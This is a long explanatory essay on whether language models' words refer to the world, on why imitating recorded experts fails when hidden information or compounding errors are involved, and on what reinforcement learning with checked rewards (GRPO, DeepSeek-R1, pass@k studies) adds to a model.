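Real systems raise the same issue. SayCan, a robot system from 2022, used a language model to break an instruction into steps that a robot could carry out. Its developers didn't train the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so dropping a cup would not have changed the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that connecting the language model to a robot didn't give it any new ability to refer. They are more hopeful about recent robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects perception and action to success. But some of that training uses recorded movements, and where the goal is only to reproduce a recording, the problem is the same as the imagined model's.

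### What does a rater select for?

The argument from RLHF has a gap, because judges reward what they believe. Suppose judges compare answers to 100 factual questions and are mistaken about 10. A model that always gave the true answer would win their approval on 90 questions, while a model that always gave the answer they believed would win it on all 100. So training slightly favours states that track the judges' beliefs over states that track the facts. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, the judges rank answers only by truthfulness, which assumes that they can tell how truthful an answer is.

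The model's words may still refer to the world. A pupil can learn about Rome even if the history teacher gets some dates wrong. But the pupil's words are about Rome mostly because the teacher's and textbooks' words were already about Rome, and the teacher's marks add little. If the same is true of language models, the argument for reference rests mostly on testimony, and moving RLHF out of the paper's abstract was an improvement.

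The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects to the RLHF argument for a different reason. He finds it odd that a fairly marginal stage of training should determine whether a model's words mean anything, when pretraining provides most of the model's ability. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and meaning are separate, since quite simple animals can have states that represent things. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't address the judges' mistakes.

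Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) ties some claims to what actually happens. If a model predicts that an invoice script will run, the reward can depend on running the script rather than on a rater's belief about it. The states that training strengthens then have the function of tracking what programs do, or at least what they do in the tests. Rewards based on database lookups still depend on testimony, because people wrote the entries. Even a perfect code checker can't check claims about dogs or uranium. RLVR therefore strengthens the argument where it applies, but a model's words about most other things still depend on testimony.

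### Harnad's reply

In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad objects that Coelho Mollo and Millière miss the difference between grounding a word directly and grounding it through other words. His example is blind people who learn about colour from sighted people and ground what they hear in their own experience. The same reasoning would apply to uranium, which people can learn about from words because they already understand enough other words, such as "metal" and "heavy", through their own senses and actions. On this view, a language model cannot ground words through testimony, because that requires some words that are already grounded and the model has none.

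In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, a published exchange with the chatbot, Harnad (2025) sets a very high requirement for grounding. A grounded system must be able to interact with the things its words refer to as well as a person can, with no time limit. In his view, only a robot could do this. He classes language models with dictionaries, as ungrounded tools for grounded users. He also dismisses talk of "hybrid" systems, comparing a robot that had learned some words for itself and also used a language model to a toddler with a dictionary.

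This is a strong reply to the analogy with people. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves call a model's complete dependence on testimony a substantial difference from the biological case. But they and Harnad are partly answering different questions. Harnad asks when words mean something to the system that uses them, while Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the system's states are about things and don't claim that it understands. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what use referential grounding is if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that it allows a state to be wrong about something, whereas smoke can indicate fire but can't be wrong about it.

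Harnad's requirement may also be too strict. Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, is somewhat sceptical that understanding needs senses or a body, and suggests that text's origins in the world could count as a sort of grounding. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) takes a middle position, that an agent must act and receive the results but can do so in a purely digital environment. A coding assistant can open, change and delete files, so it can interact with what "file" refers to. Harnad would probably call this a fragment of the full ability, which is how he describes playing chess. But on his own account people ground words a few at a time, so it isn't clear why a system would have to handle physical objects such as apples before it could ground "file".

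Other critics reject the whole approach. Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that living organisms achieve grounding through encounters with a world that matters to them, and that language coordinates with this connection but can't create it. On this view, even a robot that learned from its own successes might lack grounding.

### Meaning without reference

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that meaning lies largely in how concepts relate to one another, called their conceptual role, and that reference is not the main part of it. For instance, part of knowing what "bachelor" means is being able to infer that a bachelor has no wife. This view can explain how words like "dragon" mean something even though they refer to nothing. It also makes it more plausible that language models can learn meaning from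 text, since text is full of relations among words.

But the same relations can fit different things. On a mirror image of the Earth, most people's hearts would be on the other side and most people would write with the other hand. They could write exactly the same books as ours, but their word "left" would refer to the side we call right. Nothing in the books would distinguish the two meanings, so if "left" has a definite referent in a model's output, something besides the relations must supply it. Coelho Mollo and Millière can point to the causal chain, since the books the model was trained on came from this Earth. Harnad can point out that someone who can find a heart can work out which side is left. Piantadosi and Hill can reply that a model could reason well about left and right without settling which side "left" refers to, which is true and shows how much of meaning their view does capture.

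### Where the answer matters

Most practical questions about learning from outcomes don't depend on whether a model's words refer to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider an untrained model that, by chance, has the same weights as a trained one. They hold that its words would refer to nothing, because no history of selection gave its internal states a function. Yet no test of the two models' answers could tell them apart. Researchers therefore don't need a theory of meaning to measure whether a model learns more from acting than from reading, whether outcomes improve its forecasts, whether a correction lasts or whether a score rewards the wrong thing.

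Honesty is harder to separate from the dispute, because being honest involves saying what you believe. If a model's states aren't about anything, its statement "I was wrong about the script" may still be correct and useful to the programmer who reads it, but it can't be an honest admission.

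## Why is reading about actions different from taking them?

A language model can learn the results of people's actions from what they write, but they often leave out why they acted. A model that copies the action without knowing the reason may get a very different result.

### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem with a simple game. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Suppose developers train a model on 1,000 records of the expert's games. Each record lists the box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew.

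The expert opens box 1 in about 500 of the records and box 2 in the rest, and finds the prize every time. The model therefore learns that the expert picks each box half the time, and that whichever box someone opens has the prize in it. Both are correct as predictions about the expert.

Then the model plays the game itself. It has no idea where the prize is, so it copies the expert's habits and picks a box at random, say box 1. Let *θ* be the box with the prize and *a* the box that the player opens. If the model treats its own choice as evidence, as it would treat the expert's, it calculates

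*P*(*θ* = 1 | *a* = 1) = *P*(*a* = 1 | *θ* = 1) × *P*(*θ* = 1) / *P*(*a* = 1) = (1 × ½) / ½ = 1.

To predict whether it will find the prize, it multiplies the chance of finding it in each case (1 if the prize is in box 1, 0 if it is in box 2) by the probability of that case:

*P*(prize | *a* = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.

The model would have been just as certain about box 2. But a random choice reveals nothing about where the prize is, so the right answer is ½. To get it, the model has to treat its choice as an intervention, written do(*a* = 1), which removes the link between the expert's knowledge and the choice. The probability that the prize is in box 1 then stays at ½, and

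*P*(prize | do(*a* = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

The location of the prize is a confounder, meaning something that influences both the action and the outcome. It influenced the expert's choice, so every box opened in the records contains a prize, but it doesn't influence the model's choice. More records wouldn't help, because none of them would contain a frog either.

The same thing could happen with the invoice script that crashes on empty files. Suppose experienced programmers skip the check for an empty file only when they already know the file has customers in it. In their posts, skipping the check would always appear to work, so a coding assistant that learned from them might skip it on an unfamiliar file and cause a crash.

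Ortega and colleagues conclude that a system can learn only from the effects of its actions. Suppose a prize is hidden in one of two boxes. If the system opens box 1 and finds a frog, it learns that the prize is in box 2, but it learned nothing about the prize's location from the choice itself.

The records don't even show which calculation is right. If a host waited for the player to choose a box and then put the prize in it, the 1,000 records would look the same, and the model would be correct to predict the prize every time. To pick the right calculation, the model needs information about whether the prize was placed before or after the player chose.

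### Losing and growing more confident

When a model makes many choices in a row, treating its own choices as evidence can make it more confident each time it loses. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one that pays out 75% of the time and four that pay out 25% of the time. Their expert knows which machine is best but chooses it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. An imitator without this knowledge starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best.

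Suppose the imitator plays machine 3 and loses. If it counts its own choice as evidence, the probability that machine 3 is the best becomes

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) ≈ 33%.

Machine 3 now looks better despite the loss, because an expert would be much more likely to play it if it were the best. If the imitator treats its own choice as an intervention, the 0.6 and the 0.1 drop out of the calculation, and the probability that machine 3 is the best falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75), or about 8%.

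In one simulated run, an imitator that counted its choices as evidence played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, although machine 1 was the best. It settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. An imitator that treated its choices as interventions was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

Language models can make this mistake because their input includes the words they have already written. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that announces cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that the menu is tacos, and then announces cheeseburgers again. In the training text, a person who wrote about a menu had usually read it, so the sentence was evidence about the menu, but a sentence the model made up is not. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be small when the user's messages already make the hidden facts clear.

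*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured a similar effect on long tasks. Models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones, and prompting them to check their work didn't completely solve this. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped considerably, but older turns didn't matter in that task, and they do in most programming. Ortega and colleagues' explanation may apply here, since a document with several mistakes probably has a careless author and will contain more. But a model could also be worse at continuing from a wrong answer for other reasons.

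### When the records are enough

If the records include what the expert knew, the problem goes away. Suppose each one begins with a note giving the location of the prize. The model can read the note before it chooses, as the expert did, and its choice adds no further information about the location. The calculations then agree:

*P*(prize | *θ*, *a*) = *P*(prize | *θ*, do(*a*)).

Records of someone choosing at random would also be enough. Half of the records would show frogs, and the model would correctly learn to expect a prize half the time. Medical researchers assign treatments at random for this reason. Otherwise, doctors might give the stronger drug to the sicker patients.

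Many cases fall between these and the original game, with the expert and the learner having partly different information. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a test for whether imitation can work, based on a diagram of what causes what. The test is exact, but someone has to draw the diagram, and a person who doesn't realise that the expert had information the learner lacks will leave that information out of it.

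Outcomes can also make incomplete records useful. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers expert records that lack some of the context, where the mix of contexts may have changed since the records were made. It proves that such records can be useless for imitation and that copying them can be catastrophic, but that a learner can still benefit from them if it receives rewards for its own actions.

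Ortega and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which the model makes its own choice and an expert then reveals what they would have done. This needs an expert present during training. A recording stops being useful as soon as the model opens a different box from the expert's, because it doesn't show what would have happened next.

### One mistake leads to another

Copying has another problem, even when the records contain everything the expert knew. A good driver rarely drifts towards the edge of the road, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of how to get back. A model trained on them may drive well until its first mistake and then be unable to recover.

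Suppose an imitator makes a mistake on 1% of steps in situations the expert encountered, and a task has 100 steps. If mistakes had no lasting effects, the imitator would make about 100 × 0.01 = 1 mistake per attempt. But each mistake could lead to an unfamiliar situation, where the imitator gets every later step wrong. With *T* steps and an error rate of *e*, the imitator has *T* chances to go wrong, and each can spoil up to *T* steps, so Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell put the worst case at *T*²*e*. Here that is 100² × 0.01 = 100, or a mistake at every step.

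A less extreme example, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, credit to Kääriäinen, has an exact answer. Imagine a model that should write a row of zeros by copying the previous digit, but writes the wrong digit 1% of the time. After a slip it copies its own 1 until it slips again. The expected number of wrong digits is

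*T*/2 − (1 − (1 − 2*e*)^(*T*+1))/(4*e*) + 1/2.

| Digits | Expected mistakes if every previous digit is correct | Expected mistakes if the model continues from its own output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 29 |

Going from 10 digits to 20 multiplies the mistakes in the last column by 3.6, close to the factor of 4 expected if mistakes grew with the square of the number of digits. The growth then slows, because even after many slips the model is wrong only about half the time.

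Ross and colleagues' solution is an algorithm called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The expert performs the task first, and the learner trains on the recordings. The learner then performs the task while the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. The learner trains again on the earlier data and the new labels combined, and the cycle repeats. If the learner drifts off course in one round, it therefore has examples of how to recover in the next.

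This brings the extra cost down to roughly *uTe*, where *e* is now the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With *u* = 1, the extra cost of the 100-step task is about 1. If the expert needs five steps to recover from each mistake, the extra cost is about 5. But if a mistake ruins the rest of the task, *u* can be as large as *T*, which brings the extra cost back to 100.

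Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a track that floats in space. An imitator trained only on a person's driving kept falling off, and more recordings didn't help because the laps were nearly all alike. An imitator trained with DAgger stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., the ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. Imitators that had practised in the game eventually learned to get free.

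DAgger is only partly grounded. The game determines which situations the learner reaches, but the correction is still the expert's opinion of what to do there. If the expert is wrong about how to get Mario over an obstacle, the learner will be too.

Language agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, have the same difficulty. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) finds that an agent's situations differ more from those in the expert's recordings as a task goes on. It adapts DAgger by letting the agent start each task and having a stronger model finish it. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) also applies the method to language agents.

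### When copying avoids the penalty

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that when a model learns by copying an expert, its errors can grow in proportion to the task's length rather than its square, even without the expert there to correct it. The training has to minimize the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the expert's action, which is also the loss used in language model pretraining. The expert must also always do the same thing in the same situation, the model must use the same weights at every step, and some setting of those weights must copy the expert exactly.

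Under these conditions, the shortfall in performance is at most about

*T* log|Π| / *n*,

where *n* is the number of recordings and |Π| is the number of policies, or ways of acting, that the learner could choose from. Doubling the length of the task doubles this limit, whereas a learner with separate weights for each step could face a limit four times as high. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, access to a live expert can't improve on the result. If the expert acts partly at random, growth with the square can be unavoidable, unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

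In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't increase the shortfall as a share of the total reward. The racing game doesn't contradict this, because its controller was a simple weighted sum of pixel colours and almost certainly couldn't copy a human driver exactly. A large language model can copy much more complicated behaviour, so it may come closer to meeting Foster and colleagues' conditions. But the growing gap in the language agent study suggests that real agents still don't meet them fully. Foster and colleagues also expect live correction to have practical benefits that current theory doesn't account for.

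Their result doesn't solve the prize-or-frog problem either. No setting of the weights lets a model copy an expert who has information the model lacks, however many recordings it trains on. The model can sometimes catch up by working out the missing information during the task. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) shows that when it can do this, and early mistakes are recoverable, a learner that trains in the situations its own actions lead to can eventually match the expert's average performance, while learners that train only on recordings struggle to.

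### Can a model learn to experiment by reading?

Judea Pearl, a pioneer of the mathematics of cause and effect, has argued that a system trained only on observed data can learn associations but can't reason about actions or experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) disagree. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, they argue that a system can learn how to experiment from records of other people's experiments, and then run its own.

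One experiment tested whether an agent could learn to run experiments by imitating recordings of an expert program. It used networks of five variables, A to E, in which changing one could change others. The expert changed each variable in turn, observed the results and used them to achieve a goal, such as making E as large as possible. In every network the agent trained on, D had no effect on E, but in the test networks E depended mainly on D. The agent ran the experiments, discovered the new link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had previously produced the highest value.

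This is consistent with the prize-or-frog problem. The expert starts out knowing nothing about the network, and the recordings show all of its investigation, so its choices don't depend on anything the recordings leave out. The agent also had to run its own experiments when the researchers tested it, because watching the variables wasn't enough.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The researchers gave it four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two properties, and it could then handle cases where the answer was the third. It did so only when the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had also selected examples that worked well for the first two properties.

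A model that reads scientific papers or accounts of debugging is reading records of interventions. Pearl's objection therefore seems too strong, at least for text in which people describe what they tried and why. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that reading is as good as acting, and their networks were tiny compared with most real problems.

### Language models as experimenters

Tests on other tasks have been less encouraging. Developmental psychologists use a machine that responds to certain objects, called blickets, to study how children learn about causes. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) adapts this test for language models. In its version, the machine turns on either when any blicket is on it (the OR rule) or only when all of them are (the AND rule). The player has to find the blickets and the rule by trying combinations of objects.

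*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reviews earlier results on this task. Agents that learned by imitation failed when the blickets and rules were arranged in ways that hadn't appeared in training. Agents that learned by reinforcement failed too, so taking actions doesn't guarantee that an agent learns how causes work. Language models reliably identified OR rules but failed on AND rules. Human adults share this bias, but young children don't, and the models may have picked it up from text that adults wrote.

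*Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) separates designing an experiment from understanding its results. Language agents had to find the direct causes of an outcome with a limited budget for observations and interventions. Across 13 models and 3,802 attempts, the agents were good at interpreting conflicting evidence but bad at collecting evidence that would settle the question. With a larger budget and better tools, they tested more possible causes but still didn't hold the others fixed while testing one.

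This is surprising because holding everything else fixed is standard advice in any introduction to experiments, and the models must have read it many times. The result suggests that learning to describe a good experiment is easier than learning to run one. But the benchmark doesn't show that more training on outcomes would fix the problem, since it doesn't compare models that differ only in how they learned.

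### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that keeps making good decisions after a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a particular treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

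*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about agents that pursue multi-step goals. A "world model" here is the ability to predict what state will follow from a given state and action. Suppose a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a series of steps or fetch an engineer. If it nearly always chooses the better option, its choice reveals which is more likely to succeed. An observer can give the robot many either-or goals like this and work out the probabilities that its behaviour implies.

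If an action leads to a certain state with probability *P*, the observer's estimate is wrong by at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))),

where *n* is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle and *δ* is how far its success rate can fall short of the best possible. With *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the maximum error is 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. An agent that does well at longer tasks must therefore have a more accurate world model. But for an event with a true probability of 1%, the maximum error at 101 steps is still about 1.5 percentage points, so a capable agent could treat a rare event, such as a customer uploading an empty file, as impossible.

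Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no world model. Their main theorem covers only environments that the agent can observe completely, which excludes the prize-or-frog game and most of real life. It also doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan.

Both theorems apply however the agent was trained, so they don't rule out learning a world model by reading. In Richens and colleagues' experiment, the agents learned from records of random actions in a small simulated environment. But Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data don't contain enough information to identify one. The 1,000 records of the expert's games are equally consistent with a prize hidden in advance and with a generous host, so an agent couldn't learn from them which game it was playing.

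## How does a checked outcome change a model?

A language model that runs its own code gets the results of its own choices, instead of relying on records of what happened to someone else. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers, uses such results to train the model.

### Four attempts at a script

Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Suppose the problem is to write the invoice script, and this time one of the test files is empty.

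1. The model writes four scripts. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the scripts differ.
2. A program runs each script and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. Say the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1.
3. The training procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The result is called the advantage: *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation). The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5 here, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1.
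4. The procedure adjusts the weights slightly, making every token of the first and fourth scripts more likely and every token of the second and third less likely.

The last step is similar to pretraining. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) points out that most reinforcement learning of language models looks like supervised learning on text the model wrote itself. GRPO also limits how far one update can move a token's probability, and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version.

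A reward of 1 doesn't show which line of the script led to it, so every token in the first script gets the same +1. Comparing scripts gradually shows which lines help. If both passing scripts check for an empty file and neither failing script does, the check's advantages add up to +2. If all four scripts open with the same line, that line's advantages add up to zero. A pointless comment in the first script gets +1, but over many groups it should appear in failures about as often as in successes. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) derives the general rule that GRPO strengthens whatever is more common in the successes than in the failures on the same problem.

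This applies only to what the checker can detect. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding a model's final answer does not ensure that the reasoning it writes beforehand leads to that answer, or that a reader could check the reasoning.

If all four scripts pass or all four fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the rewards don't change the model. A person who saw four failures would at least learn that the problem was hard. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes adding a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which keeps the formula from dividing 0 by 0 in these cases.

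Larger groups are more likely to contain both passes and failures, but they help little when the model almost never solves the problem. A group of 16 attempts almost always contains both if the model solves the problem half the time. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, about 15% of groups contain both, and if it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, about 0.16% do.

### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known demonstration of GRPO is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company started with a model of 671 billion weights that it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It then used reinforcement learning, skipping the usual stage in which a model first copies worked solutions. The reward depended equally on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed a required layout. A program compared maths answers with reference answers and ran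 tests on code.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, up from 15.6% before training. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%. Its answers also became much longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this to copy.

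R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an answer. To fix this, DeepSeek trained another version on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. An early version of that model scored 59.0% on the AIME, and more reinforcement learning brought it back up to 74.0%. The finished model, R1, reached 79.8%. Copying a more human style therefore seems to have lowered accuracy, which reinforcement learning with checked answers then restored, though DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small number of examples.

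### One bit or hundreds

A pass or fail conveys at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. It conveys less when the result is predictable. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, each result conveys about 0.08 bits on average. DeepSeek's 16 attempts at a question could each run to 32,768 tokens, so about half a million tokens could yield at most 16 bits of pass-or-fail feedback. A reward can be finer than pass or fail, as when a forecast's score depends on its stated probability.

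Text provides a target at every token. If a model's loss averages 0.5 nats (about 0.72 bits) per token, a worked solution of 1,000 tokens conveys about 720 bits. *SRPO* (2026) reports that methods in which a model scores each token of an attempt need 10 to 100 times fewer training steps than methods that give a reward only at the end.

But many of those 720 bits are about wording. The person who wrote the solution had to choose between "so" and "therefore", and a model that copies the solution has to learn this choice along with the mathematics. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues argue in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) that a reward contains much less information but that nearly all of it is relevant. If so, a model should be able to learn from rewards by changing very little.

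Morris and colleagues tested this by freezing a model with about 7 billion weights and training only 13 extra numbers that adjust it. Reinforcement learning raised its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 76% to 91%, while training it to copy worked solutions raised the score to 83%. With 120 extra numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and copying reached 84%. The gap between the two methods supports their argument, but the size of the improvement is less certain. A table in the same paper uses another team's figure of 88.2% for the model before this training, so part of the gain may have come from learning how to present an answer.

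### Why text comes first

As Patel argued, reinforcement learning needs some right answers to reinforce. With GRPO, a network with no pretraining would fail every attempt in every group, so every advantage would be zero and training would never start. DeepSeek says its base model was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, so it could produce plausible candidate solutions. It also says some of the web pages in the training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may not have developed its style of reasoning entirely on its own.

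Reinforcement learning can improve a model after surprisingly little pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with a billion weights and tried reinforcement learning on copies saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens, the model got about 2% of GSM8K problems right, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%, though some runs that started this early failed to improve. On harder problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text increased the benefit of reinforcement learning much more than making the model four times larger.

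A developer with a limited budget may still have to choose between training on text and training on outcomes. When Bansal and colleagues had about 23 worked solutions to each problem, training a model to copy them solved more problems within 32 attempts than reinforcement learning did. With only one solution per problem, reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt and roughly as well over many attempts. Few subjects have that many good solutions to every problem, but where they exist, training on them can be more efficient. They also tried averaging the updates from the two methods. Among the approaches that used one solution per problem, averaging solved the most problems within 32 attempts but did worse on the first attempt.

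### One try or many

If training only rewards solutions that a model already produces, it may not teach the model anything new. The usual test measures pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, its chance of solving it within *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Imagine a test with two problems. Before training, a model solves the first problem 10% of the time and the second 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second.

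| | Average success in 1 try | Average success in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. On every maths benchmark they used, the trained models did better with one try per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. With 128 tries, one base model solved about 9% more of a benchmark's problems than its trained version. They concluded that RLVR makes a model's existing solutions more frequent but doesn't add new ones.

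With enough tries, a model can get a maths answer right by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the GSM8K problems it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of 25. They also saw the pattern in programming tasks, where it is almost impossible to pass every test by guessing.

Smaller studies have found much the same. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report by practitioners, tested a model before and after training on 30 problems, with 64 tries at each. The base model solved 20 and the trained model solved 19, including none of the ten that the base model had failed. The team cancelled a longer training run as a result. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 problems that a model got right only after training, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 tries.

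Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, draw the same conclusion from less favourable numbers. Training raised their model's success rate within 256 tries from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take the initial 94.5% as proof that the model already had the knowledge, but by Yue and colleagues' measure, the increase is a small expansion in what the model can solve.

If RLVR only made a model produce its most likely solutions more often, a sampling method that favours those solutions should give the same gain without training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* on 120 AIME problems, where training had raised a small model's score from 10.0% to 19.3%. The sampling method gave no consistent improvement. They then had the base model write each answer, but used the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's.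 Replacing about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% on its own.

Even at 4%, the training could have taught the model a lot. The answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 choices per answer, and each one can change everything after it. Similarly, a chess player who got expert advice on one move in 25 might win many more games.

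### Rewards from a coin toss

A higher score after RLVR may not be due to the checking. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues showed in 2025 that some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math, improve substantially even when the rewards are random or wrong. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three such rewards: a coin toss, a reward of 1 for incorrect answers and 0 for correct ones, and a reward for answers that match a common mistake.

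A coin-toss reward does not depend on the answer, so each answer's advantage averages out at zero. One explanation for the improvement is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's pretraining data and further training made it more likely to reproduce the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable results in this field to contamination. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes a different mechanism, in which GRPO's limit on each update interacts with random rewards to change how widely the model spreads its probabilities. The training data it used did not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's, as far as its authors could tell. Both explanations could be partly right.

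Learning from a reward set by a coin toss isn't grounded, because nothing that happens to the script can affect the reward. The same algorithm produces grounded learning when the reward comes from running the script. To find out how much the outcomes contributed, researchers would need to compare training on real rewards with training on random ones. This comparison is particularly important for Qwen models, which Morris, Yue and Zhang and their colleagues all used.

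### Finding what the base model can't

The main challenge to Yue and colleagues comes from longer training. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 project that claimed prolonged reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. *What Broke & Why* describes ProRL's recipe as more steps, a wide variety of tasks and regular resets of the earlier model that GRPO uses as a reference. The practitioners didn't test this recipe and say their result leaves the question open. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, one run continued for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, and accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper interprets as a modest improvement in reasoning.

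Bansal and colleagues blame the training stage before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to copy worked solutions. After that stage, reinforcement learning improved the model's success on its first try but slightly reduced its success within 32 tries. When they skipped the copying stage, reinforcement learning improved both. This can't fully explain Yue and colleagues' results, because their maths models had also skipped that stage. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 tries, while the base models in Yue and colleagues' study often needed more than that to catch up.

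The clearest evidence for new abilities comes from a toy problem in which Abdulsalam and colleagues controlled everything the model had read. The model learned to shorten strings of letters using fixed rules. One rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The researchers then set problems whose ordinary solutions were too long for the 256 tokens available. The model could finish only by combining rules, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", and none of its pretraining examples combined rules this way.

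With 1,024 tries at each of 80 problems, the base model solved 17.5% of them and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 tries. The reward depended only on the layout and the final letter, so the model could have earned it with invalid steps, but the researchers checked every step and found that it increasingly used valid combinations. A model trained only to copy its own successful attempts improved faster at first, then stalled and made many more invalid steps. Copying a successful attempt repeats any invalid step in it, whereas GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, also learns from failed attempts.

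Abdulsalam and colleagues report a similar result from training Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, to simplify logic circuits. Training let the model find solutions within 16 tries that it had rarely found in 1,024, and some of its shortcuts worked on a type of problem that had never required them in training. This is probably the strongest recent evidence that a language model can learn a new procedure from an exact checker, though the task is narrow.

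Failing 1,024 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds on average once in 10,000 tries has about a 90% chance of failing all 1,024. Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, so the dispute is partly about how rare a solution has to be before we call it new. For someone who needs a working script, going from one success in 10,000 to one in two is a new ability, even if the base model might have produced the script given unlimited time.

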